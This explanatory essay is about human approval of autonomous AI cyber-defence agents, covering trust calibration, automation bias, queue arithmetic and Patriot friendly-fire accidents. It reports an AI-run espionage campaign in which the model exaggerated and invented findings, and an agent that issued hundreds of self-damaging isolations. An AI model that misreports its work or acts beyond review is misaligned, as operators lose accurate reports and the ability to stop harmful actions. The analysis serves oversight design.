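# Calibrating Operator Trust in Fast Autonomous Cyber Operations

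## What the operator oversees and what calibrated trust means

An autonomous cyber operation is a sequence of offensive or defensive actions on computer networks that software chooses and carries out without a person directing each step. The software is now usually an AI agent, which is a language model with access to tools. The agent plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, distinguishes agents, which act on other systems themselves, from ordinary generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use.

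Many organisations use an approval step, where an automated action waits until a person, the operator, accepts or rejects it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. How much safety the operator adds depends a good deal on whether their trust in the agent is "calibrated", which is researchers' term for trust that matches what the agent can do.

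### What the agent does

Defence starts from logs, the running records that computers and network equipment keep of logins, programs and connections. A security operations centre is the team that watches these logs and responds to alerts. Much of its work was automated before language models arrived, with one kind of software raising alerts and another running scripted responses. Between those two steps, analysts judged which alerts were real and chose the response, as Boboila, Cadet and colleagues explain in *BlueSTAR* (2026), their account of an experimental defence agent. An autonomous defence agent takes over these decisions from the analysts.

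Its responses are mostly familiar. Isolating a machine cuts it off from the network, so an intruder on it cannot reach other machines. Revoking a credential cancels a password, certificate or login session that somebody may have stolen. Blocking traffic stops connections to or from a suspect address, and patching repairs the flaw that let the attacker in. *DeepStage* (2026), which describes another research agent, also counts passive steps such as recording more detailed logs. These steps don't disrupt users, but mistakenly isolating a machine or revoking a credential can cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

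*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed set of rules for governing such agents, describes one mistake of this kind. An approved bulk migration renames thousands of files on an important server that runs a service for customers. Ransomware also renames files as it encrypts them, so the agent isolates the server, ends the open sessions and freezes an account the service runs on. This takes the service down while customers are using it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) mentions a worse mistake, quarantining the only working DNS server, the machine that turns names into network addresses. Without it, most other services on the network stop working too.

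Some of these errors are easy to reverse. A team can reconnect an isolated machine within minutes, but it can't recover a deleted account or a revoked certificate. Other steps are unsafe for any agent to take. Boboila and colleagues give the example of resetting the main administrator password on a Windows network. Copies of the password are stored in service settings and scheduled tasks that nobody can reliably list, so an automatic reset could break an unknown number of services and tasks. In this case, the agent can only restrict the account and hand the problem to a person.

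Offensive operations use many of the same skills as defensive ones. An attacking agent generally looks for exposed machines, gets in through a flaw or a stolen password, gains higher privileges, moves to further machines, and then copies, alters or disrupts something. Its operator has different things to check from a defender's, chiefly whether this is the right target and whether the effects will spread to somebody else's systems. Boboila and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an AI system did 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about thirty targets and people intervened at four to six decision points. They also cite a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, in which autonomous agents took thousands of separate actions. These are examples of machine speed, a pace at which a person cannot examine each step before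 the next one follows.

### Approving, watching and hearing about it later

Such an agent can work with a person under three basic arrangements, though engineers also use finer scales called levels of automation. Under approve-first, the agent waits for consent before acting. Under a veto window, it acts after a delay unless somebody stops it. Under act-and-report, it acts at once and a person reviews the action afterwards.

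The better-known vocabulary comes from weapons policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) matches "human in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. "Human on the loop" comes closest to its operator-supervised weapons. Under the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), these weapons can select and engage targets without further input once activated, but an operator can override them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its rules do not apply to a cyber team that borrows these terms.

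"On the loop" means that a person is watching and has a stop button, but it doesn't specify how long that person has to press it. If an agent isolates a server half a second after deciding to, the operator is in practice working under act-and-report, whatever the procedure document calls it. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that a dashboard amounts to oversight only if a qualified person can both understand the action and override it within the time allowed.

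The same software can operate under more than one of the three arrangements. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, though its manufacturer says the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Similarly, one organisation may let a defence agent revoke certificates freely but make it wait before touching a server, while another may do the reverse.

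### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The usual definitions come from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that the system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trustworthiness is what the system can actually do.

Operators' trust in an agent often differs from their reliance on it. An analyst who thinks poorly of the agent may approve its request anyway because forty more are waiting. Another may think highly of it and still reject a request, because they would be blamed for an outage but probably not for a missed intrusion. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the things that shape reliance independently of trust. An approval rate of 98 per cent is therefore weak evidence of what the operators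 believe. Benk and Sokol (2026) note in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that studies often use the same count, how often people go along with the AI, to measure both trust and reliance.

Whether an operator can trust the agent depends on the whole installation, not only on the language model inside it. Boboila and colleagues showed this with a trial that logged the agent's actions but did not execute them. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, the raw logs of a network under attack. It issued 469 actions, of which 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine and five would have deleted an account that the network's certificate system depends on. When they added a layer of software that sorted the logs by who had done what, the same model issued four actions in seven minutes. All four were correct, and they contained the attack.

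### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and trustworthiness with three measures.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. If an agent's isolations are right 99 times in 100, an operator with calibrated trust expects about one bad isolation in a hundred. An operator who thinks the agent never errs overtrusts it, and one who expects every fifth isolation to be wrong distrusts it. Overtrust leads to misuse, Lee and See's term for relying on automation more than it deserves. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

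Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose a bad update to the agent's detection rules cuts its accuracy from 99 per cent to 70, but after a week of odd requests the operator trusts it only slightly less. This is poor resolution, because a large change in capability has produced only a small change in trust.

Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right time. An operator with functional specificity can be confident in the agent's certificate revocations but wary of its server isolations, instead of applying one opinion of the agent to both. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as time and circumstances change. In the ransomware mix-up, the agent may deserve trust about mass file renaming on most nights of the year but very little on the night of a migration, and an operator with good temporal specificity would trust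 it less that night.

Calibrated trust sometimes means leaving the controls alone, so it is not the same as suspicion. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the flight computer handles the launch better.

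Calibrating trust against accuracy requires knowing which outputs were accurate. Benk and Sokol argue that this works for well-defined problems and breaks down where nobody can establish the right answer, or where people disagree about the goal. Network defence has both kinds of problem. Somebody can look up whether a burst of renaming was a migration, but not whether it was right to take a hospital's booking system offline on a one-in-three chance of an intruder. Early action is even harder to score because, as Boboila and colleagues observe, its benefit is invisible when it works. Calibration still seems the right aim for an approval queue, where most requests do have a discoverable answer, but the accuracy figure an operator calibrates to will usually be an estimate.

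### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is following an automated cue instead of checking. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, such as approving the isolation of the server that was only migrating. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, such as an intruder the agent never noticed. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Algorithm aversion is rejecting correct automated advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

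A single remedy, such as a training day about the agent's failures, probably won't fix all of these problems, because their causes differ. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people never look at the evidence against the machine, from a strong form, in which they look at it and defer to the machine anyway. The weak form is a failure of attention and closely resembles complacency. The paper finds the strong form, a failure of belief, in the 2003 incidents in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. It also reports earlier experiments suggesting that belief in the computer's superiority matters a lot when the contrary evidence is in plain view, and that attention and effort matter much more when the evidence takes work to find.

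Requiring operators to open the log before approving a request should help those who were not looking at it, but it does little for an operator who reads the log, sees the migration notice and concludes that the agent must know something. Warnings about the agent's errors may make that operator less deferential, but they can also cause algorithm aversion in colleagues, who then refuse good requests and leave real intrusions open. Explanations are risky too. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice helped people tell good answers from bad ones.

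Improving the approval step also does not address the agent's omissions, because the queue contains only what the agent proposed. If the agent misses an intruder, the operator has no proposal to review.

### An invented shift

The following sections use a worked example whose figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy. A network-defence agent proposes 1,200 actions in an eight-hour shift, and twelve of them are wrong. Two operators work the shift under approve-first, so no action runs until one of them accepts it. An operator needs four minutes to review a proposed action carefully by reading the evidence, checking for planned maintenance and seeing what depends on the machine.

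Two numbers describe how well the operators perform. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions put to them that they reject, so it is 75 per cent if they stop nine of the twelve. A false rejection occurs when they refuse one of the shift's 1,188 correct actions. Nobody knows in advance which twelve actions are wrong on a real shift, so one way to measure the catch rate is to mix planted errors, which are harmless test items known to be wrong, in with the real requests.

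An operator who approves everything makes the right decision 99 per cent of the time and never obstructs a good action, but has a catch rate of zero. Their trust may even be well calibrated in the plain sense, since they expect the agent to be right 99 times in 100 and it is. But their trust lacks specificity, because they can't tell where the twelve bad actions are likely to be. It is too early to call this automation bias, because Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload, and whether this workload is reasonable is still to be worked out.

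From outside, the records of this shift look impeccable, with a named person's consent beside each of the 1,200 requests. Lumbroso complains that someone who understands nothing about an output can satisfy much of present-day oversight. He faults approving something whose grounds nobody could retrieve, but not approving quickly, since a quick "yes" can follow real deliberation. The question for anyone who runs an approval step is therefore whether the operator's consent changes what happens or only records it.

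## Working out whether a person has time to decide

An operator's consent can change what happens only if the operator has time to form a judgement. Checking this means comparing how long the action can wait with how long a person needs to answer, and comparing how fast requests arrive over the whole shift with how fast the operators can review them. An approval step can pass the first test but fail the second. For example, a four-minute review is quick enough for almost any patch, but not if 500 other requests are ahead of it.

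Suppose an agent wants to isolate a machine before an intruder spreads from it to a second one. Some of the available time has gone before the request appears, because the agent first had to notice the intrusion. Carrying out the isolation takes a little more. The operator has what remains:

time left for the operator = time until the harm − time to detect − time to carry out the action

Approve-first is workable if the wait in the queue plus the review usually fits within the action's deadline. An operator usually has days to approve a patch, which has to be in place before attackers use the flaw it repairs. They may have minutes to approve an isolation, which has to happen before the intruder moves on.

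### From disclosure to exploitation

Current estimates of when attackers typically first use a flaw range from seven days before its disclosure to 298 days after. They differ mostly because they measure different things.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), from Luxembourg's government-backed Computer Incident Response Center, reports the longest gap. It covers 3,758 flaws with public evidence of exploitation. Where that evidence came after disclosure, the median gap was 298 days. For 69 flaws it came before disclosure, by a median of 4.3 days. The 298 days is a poor guide to how long a patch can wait, because most of the dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. Such data are also easy to get wrong. In the researchers' first run, 40 per cent of the exploitation dates came from published attack code that one source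 had filed as actual attacks.

Security companies report much shorter times, but shorter times also help them sell their products and services. Rapid7 put the average at three days for the third quarter of 2026, with 71 per cent of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Its sample was 43 serious flaws that attackers had newly begun to exploit. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation typically began before a patch existed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the median on the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Part of that fall may be an artefact. If the tracker groups flaws by year of disclosure, its figures for recent years don't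 yet include slow cases, such as a flaw disclosed in 2026 and first exploited in 2029.

All these averages also leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody has exploited. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an academic study from Queen Mary University of London, counted them for a group of large American firms. Before April 2026, when the firms received early access to an AI model that finds such flaws, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the flaws in their software within a month of disclosure. Afterwards the share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms without access.

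An operator reviewing a patch request usually has time to decide. For those firms' software, the chance of exploitation within a month was about one in seventy. Even on Rapid7's three-day average, a four-minute review takes less than a thousandth of the interval. If attackers were already using the flaw before the patch existed, approving the patch a few minutes sooner does not make up for the days already lost. In that case, the urgent request is for a stopgap, such as blocking traffic to the exposed service.

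### From first entry to spread

Containment leaves a person much less time to decide. The usual measure is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. Government and academic figures are hard to find, so most discussions use figures from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software for detecting and stopping intrusions and so benefits when customers think they are too slow. It reports that breakout took an average of 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The average in its 2018 report was 1 hour and 58 minutes.

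*AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time because AI agents have made it less informative. In one of the company's cases, an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked it. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes from the server that controls the network's accounts. These are scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse. A CrowdStrike executive estimates that attacking agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, while a person at a keyboard issues dozens an hour. Nobody could approve a response to each command at that pace, but containment rarely requires it, because isolating one machine cuts off all the commands that run through it.

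Kutscher reports that Mandiant's median time between a first intrusion and the hand-off to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This isn't a breakout time. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original break-in, so the hand-off requires hardly any further work. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that the pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations.

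For planning, the average breakout time of 29 minutes is a reasonable first guess at the deadline for isolating a machine, though many intruders will be faster. Detection uses up part of that time. Columbus describes a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, in which detection took 19 minutes. Detection that slow would leave ten minutes for the queue, the review and the isolation, which is enough for a careful four-minute review if somebody starts it almost at once. A 27-second breakout leaves no time for that review, so the choice is between letting the agent act alone and accepting that the intruder will reach a second machine.

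### The queue in the invented shift

Whether an operator can start reviewing a request immediately depends on the queue. In the hypothetical shift, two operators receive 1,200 requests in eight hours. They have 57,600 seconds of working time between them, so to handle every request without taking breaks, they can spend an average of 48 seconds on each, while a careful review takes four minutes.

The requests arrive at 150 an hour and each needs a fifteenth of an hour, so the load is

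150 × 1/15 = 10 operators' full time.

Together, the two operators can review 30 requests an hour but receive 150, so the backlog grows by 120 an hour. A request that arrives seven minutes into the shift waits 28 minutes before anyone opens it, which is nearly the whole of an average breakout time. One that arrives after an hour waits four hours.

If the operators still spend four minutes on each request, they will have reviewed 240 by the end of the shift. Those would include two or three of the twelve wrong actions if the errors are spread evenly. The other 960 requests will still be waiting, and about 950 of them are correct. The operators are more likely to speed up, in which case the records will look flawless again but each review will be a fifth as long.

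The ratio of load to capacity is called utilisation:

utilisation = arrival rate × review time ÷ number of operators

Here utilisation is 5. At any value above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the requests keep coming. But keeping utilisation just below 1 isn't enough, because requests arrive unevenly. When none are waiting, the operators lose working time that they can't save for later, and when several arrive together, a backlog forms that only spare capacity can clear. For example, two operators at 50 per cent utilisation can handle an extra 15 requests an hour, so they clear a backlog of ten in 40 minutes. At 95 per cent, they can handle only an extra 1.5 an hour, so the same backlog takes more than six and a half hours.

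Queueing theory gives a simple formula for two operators who share one queue, if requests arrive at random around a steady rate and review times vary widely around their average. With utilisation written as *u*, the long-run average wait before a review starts is

average wait = review time × *u*² ÷ (1 − *u*²)

As *u* approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. For four-minute reviews the results are:

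| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average wait before review | Share waiting over 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | 1 minute | under 0.1% |
| 24 | 0.80 | 7 minutes | 6% |
| 27 | 0.90 | 17 minutes | 24% |
| 28.5 | 0.95 | 37 minutes | 50% |
| 29.7 | 0.99 | 3 hours 17 minutes | 87% |

The last column matters because a 25-minute wait and a four-minute review add up to 29 minutes, the average breakout time. At 90 per cent utilisation, about a quarter of requests miss that deadline, even though the average answer takes 21 minutes. Anyone testing an approval step should therefore measure the share of late answers as well as the average response time.

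Waits during an intrusion are probably longer than the table shows, because the formula assumes that requests arrive at a steady rate, but an intrusion produces a burst of them. Requests therefore wait longest when there is the least time to decide. A team that measures utilisation over a quiet month will overestimate how well it can cope during an attack.

The organisation has only a few ways to bring the invented shift under control. It could hire enough operators to have twelve, six times the present staff, which would keep the average wait under a minute. Ten would not be enough, because utilisation would be exactly 1 and the queue would still have no stable length. It could shorten the reviews, but reaching 80 per cent utilisation with two people would leave 38 seconds for each, barely enough to read the agent's summary. Or it could send the operators fewer requests. At 80 per cent utilisation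 and four minutes per review, two people can handle 192 requests in a shift, or 16 per cent of the total. The other 84 per cent would have to run under a veto window or act-and-report, so it is important to sort the actions by consequence first.

### Does waiting for review mean losing?

Some writers conclude that approval steps are a mistake in a fast conflict, however well an organisation staffs them. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, published this argument in a May 2026 opinion piece. The author argues that AI can shrink the time a defender needs to observe and interpret an attack to almost nothing, but not the time a person needs to decide. In some operations, the author writes, human review is "the step that ensures we lose", because an adversary willing to remove the person altogether can act at machine speed while the defender acts at human speed, and the gap widens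 as the tools improve.

The piece limits its claim to contested environments and capable adversaries, and accepts that reviewers sometimes catch real errors. It is more critical of reviewers who can't keep up, since they delay the defence without making it safer. The invented shift illustrates this, and the argument seems right on this point.

U.S. Cyber Command is already planning for faster responses. It asked for $138 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million the year before. In budget documents quoted by Matishak (2026) in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, the command calls for responses "faster than human operators alone can achieve".

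Much of the delay in getting human approval can be time spent in a queue. AFCEA's *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize-winning essay, calls a 20-minute approval window "an eternity" against an autonomous attacker. It gives no source for the 20 minutes, but the figure is close to the 21 minutes that two operators take at 90 per cent utilisation. Requests spend 17 of those minutes queueing and only four being considered by a person. Sending the operators 15 requests an hour instead of 27 would cut the total to about five minutes without removing anybody from the decision.

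The premise that attackers will dispense with people is also weaker than it sounds. In the November 2025 espionage campaign, AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people stepped in at four to six points. Anthropic, whose Claude model the attackers used, published the division of labour in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. People approved the move from scouting to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

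These attackers used approve-first at the points they cared about most, and their system still made several requests a second at its peak. They also had to check its work, because Claude exaggerated some findings and invented others. The evidence is limited because Anthropic could see only the activity on its own model, which it also sells for defence. The comparison with defenders is also uneven, because an attacker who pauses for ten minutes usually loses little, while a defender's deadline depends on what the intruder does next. Still, the campaign shows that an operation can include a few well-placed approvals and remain very fast.

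Another reply to the speed argument is that removing an approval step does little to speed up defence, because most of the delay lies elsewhere. After the 19-minute detection at the Dutch institute, the team took 19 hours to draw up a containment plan and begin its response, then nine more to contain the attack. A 20-minute approval would add about 1 per cent to those 28 hours. The institute is an extreme case, because its volunteers had to assemble in person, but slow defence is common. Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. Mosk cites research finding that flaws already under attack stay unpatched for a median of nine days after detection.

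This reply is strongest for organisations that don't yet have a good defence agent. An agent that detects an intrusion and plans the response in seconds removes the other delays, which may leave approval as the longest step. An organisation should time each stage of its own response to find out which situation it is in.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers' tools worked faster, more exhaustively and more cheaply than people do, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that they were noisy enough to detect easily.

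If that is right, much of the work of defence happens before an intrusion begins. Deleting a forgotten access key in a quiet week has no 29-minute deadline, so a person can review it properly. The deletion also prevents the intrusion that would later have flooded the approval queue. An organisation that removes its approval step but leaves such keys in place has probably fixed the wrong problem.

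The finding covers one autumn's attacks and may not hold for long. A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no deliberately planted flaw and that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours. A four-minute review still fits within that deadline, but a patch waiting in an overloaded queue may miss it.

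The speed argument also leaves out the harm from the agent's own mistakes. Martin reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, did not think autonomous defence was mature enough to rely on. Dropping approval in the invented shift would let 1,188 correct actions run on time and twelve wrong ones run unchecked. If the wrong actions only disconnect twelve laptops for ten minutes, dropping approval is worthwhile. If one of them disconnects the only working DNS server, the agent could take down most of the network before the intruder does.

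## How operators and automation failed together in air defence

Air defence crews have supervised machine-speed automation since the 1980s. When crews shot down the wrong aircraft, investigators usually worked out what the computer reported, what the crew saw and how long they had to decide. Few mistakes in cyber operations have left records as detailed, so these accidents are some of the best evidence on how an approval step fails under pressure.

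### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer follows each object the radar detects, which crews call a track, and classifies it partly by how it flies. In semi-automatic mode, which is an approve-first arrangement, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator has a veto window.

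Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that its designers adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There was little else to hit there, so a mistaken shot was an acceptable risk. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and airliners. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the logic handled unusual or ambiguous tracks too poorly for Patriot's job, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode.

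The Army changed its mind about automatic operation during the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds, and the Army was very pleased with the results. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's assigned job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

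### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it marked on their screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

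The battery's crew had few ways to discover the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no wider picture of the airspace.

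The missing IFF reply added little to the computer's classification of the track as a missile, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria. The missing reply must have looked like confirmation, but an operator who treated it as separate evidence would have counted the same fact twice.

The crew could also have waited, and the British board of inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits may die if the missile is real, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation found the crew had followed those rules and had not been negligent.

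### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley explains that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. This in effect added an approval step, because the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's account of the failure on 2 April. A battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery detected the same object and concluded that it was heading for them. Each report made the other units more confident that the object was a missile. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot.

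Hawley tells the last step differently. The officer directing the battle at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first launcher to become ready fired by itself at a false ballistic missile track created by radar interference. When the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker to find the target, it detected the F/A-18 instead.

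According to Central Command, a person approved a launch on bad information, but according to Hawley, nobody meant to approve one. Hawley had spoken to the investigators, so his version, which appeared more than twelve years later, deserves weight. However, it is hard to reconcile with a summary stating that the centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details.

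If Hawley is right, the new approval step helped to cause the accident, because the control used to get the system ready also allowed it to fire. A cyber team could make the same mistake with a pause button. An operator who resumes a paused agent only to look at its queue may cause it to run everything in the queue.

The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding's *Machine Failing*, a political scientist's study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could produce false missile tracks when following the same aircraft. The second battery may therefore have helped cause the error it confirmed. A different kind of sensor might have exposed the error, but the Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably share and match their tracks.

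### Two wrong launches in eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). That is an error rate of 18 per cent. Ding gives 25 per cent, or three in twelve, by including an American F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to. The F-16's pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it, but the Patriot did not fire, so two in eleven is the better figure for wrong launches. The estimate is still rough because there were so few launches, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

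The same two errors look tiny against the amount of friendly traffic. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights:

wrong launches per friendly flight = 2 ÷ 41,000, or about 1 in 20,000

wrong launches per launch = 2 ÷ 11, or about 1 in 5

Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so a system could be wrong in a fifth of its launches even if it almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. An operator who had watched it handle ordinary traffic for weeks would have had good reason to trust it with that traffic, but much less reason to trust its reports of missiles. Trusting it equally in both cases would be the failure of specificity that Lee and See describe.

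Neither figure measures how often crews caught errors, because the accidents show only the errors they missed, not how many false tracks they noticed and left alone.

The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine correct engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or loss of life. Any change that made Patriot slower would have put some of that protection at risk.

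### Which failures were the operators'?

Investigators found faults in every part of the system:

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending jet met them | Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track |
| Command | The rules let a battery fire in self-defence on the computer's classification | By Hawley's account, an order to prepare worked as an order to fire |
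| Communication | The battery had no data link to headquarters and lacked one set of IFF codes | Two batteries and a command centre reinforced each other's error |
| Training | Crews practised firing early at generic threats and did little on false alarms | The officer in charge did not know, or forgot, what automatic mode would do |

The software fault in the Tornado case was probably the easiest to fix. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the British board thought they should have covered only the threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria might have prevented the false alarm, and then no operator would have had to catch it.

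Training explains why the operators added so little once the alarm appeared. Hawley's 2007 review, written after a general asked for a study of the accidents, describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the training courses didn't include those results. Crews practised routines for speed, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the key control positions. The British board called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", which is consistent with Hawley's account, since their training had prepared them to act as they did.

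Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in being right, and he bases his conclusion on long experience and case studies, not on an experiment. But it fits the evidence on the two modes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. If a crew always confirms, the system makes the same launches under approve-first as it would with a veto window.

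Better training alone would not have been enough. Even a perfectly sceptical missile crew in the Tornado case would have had only a minute, no transponder signal from the aircraft and no view of the wider airspace, so they would have had little to check the computer against. In the thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) reanalyses the case and warns that investigations often stop once they find an operator to blame, although the system's design may have shaped that operator's decision.

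The first remedy was too restrictive. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each launch. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, the approval step that prevented mistaken launches would probably have prevented many necessary ones too.

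Later changes were more useful. The U.S. Army added satellite radio to give battalions a better picture of the airspace. Hawley says the Army also accepted that the system can be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications. But he reported in 2017 that training was still too short, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The section on preparing operators covers the training he recommends.

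### The Vincennes: was the computer right?

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Writers on automation often present it as the opposite of the Patriot failures, saying that the computer was right and the crew ignored it. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing.

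The official record supports only the second half of that claim. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) opens with an endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who accepts that Aegis collected accurate data, including the altitude. But he writes that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which was left to human judgement.

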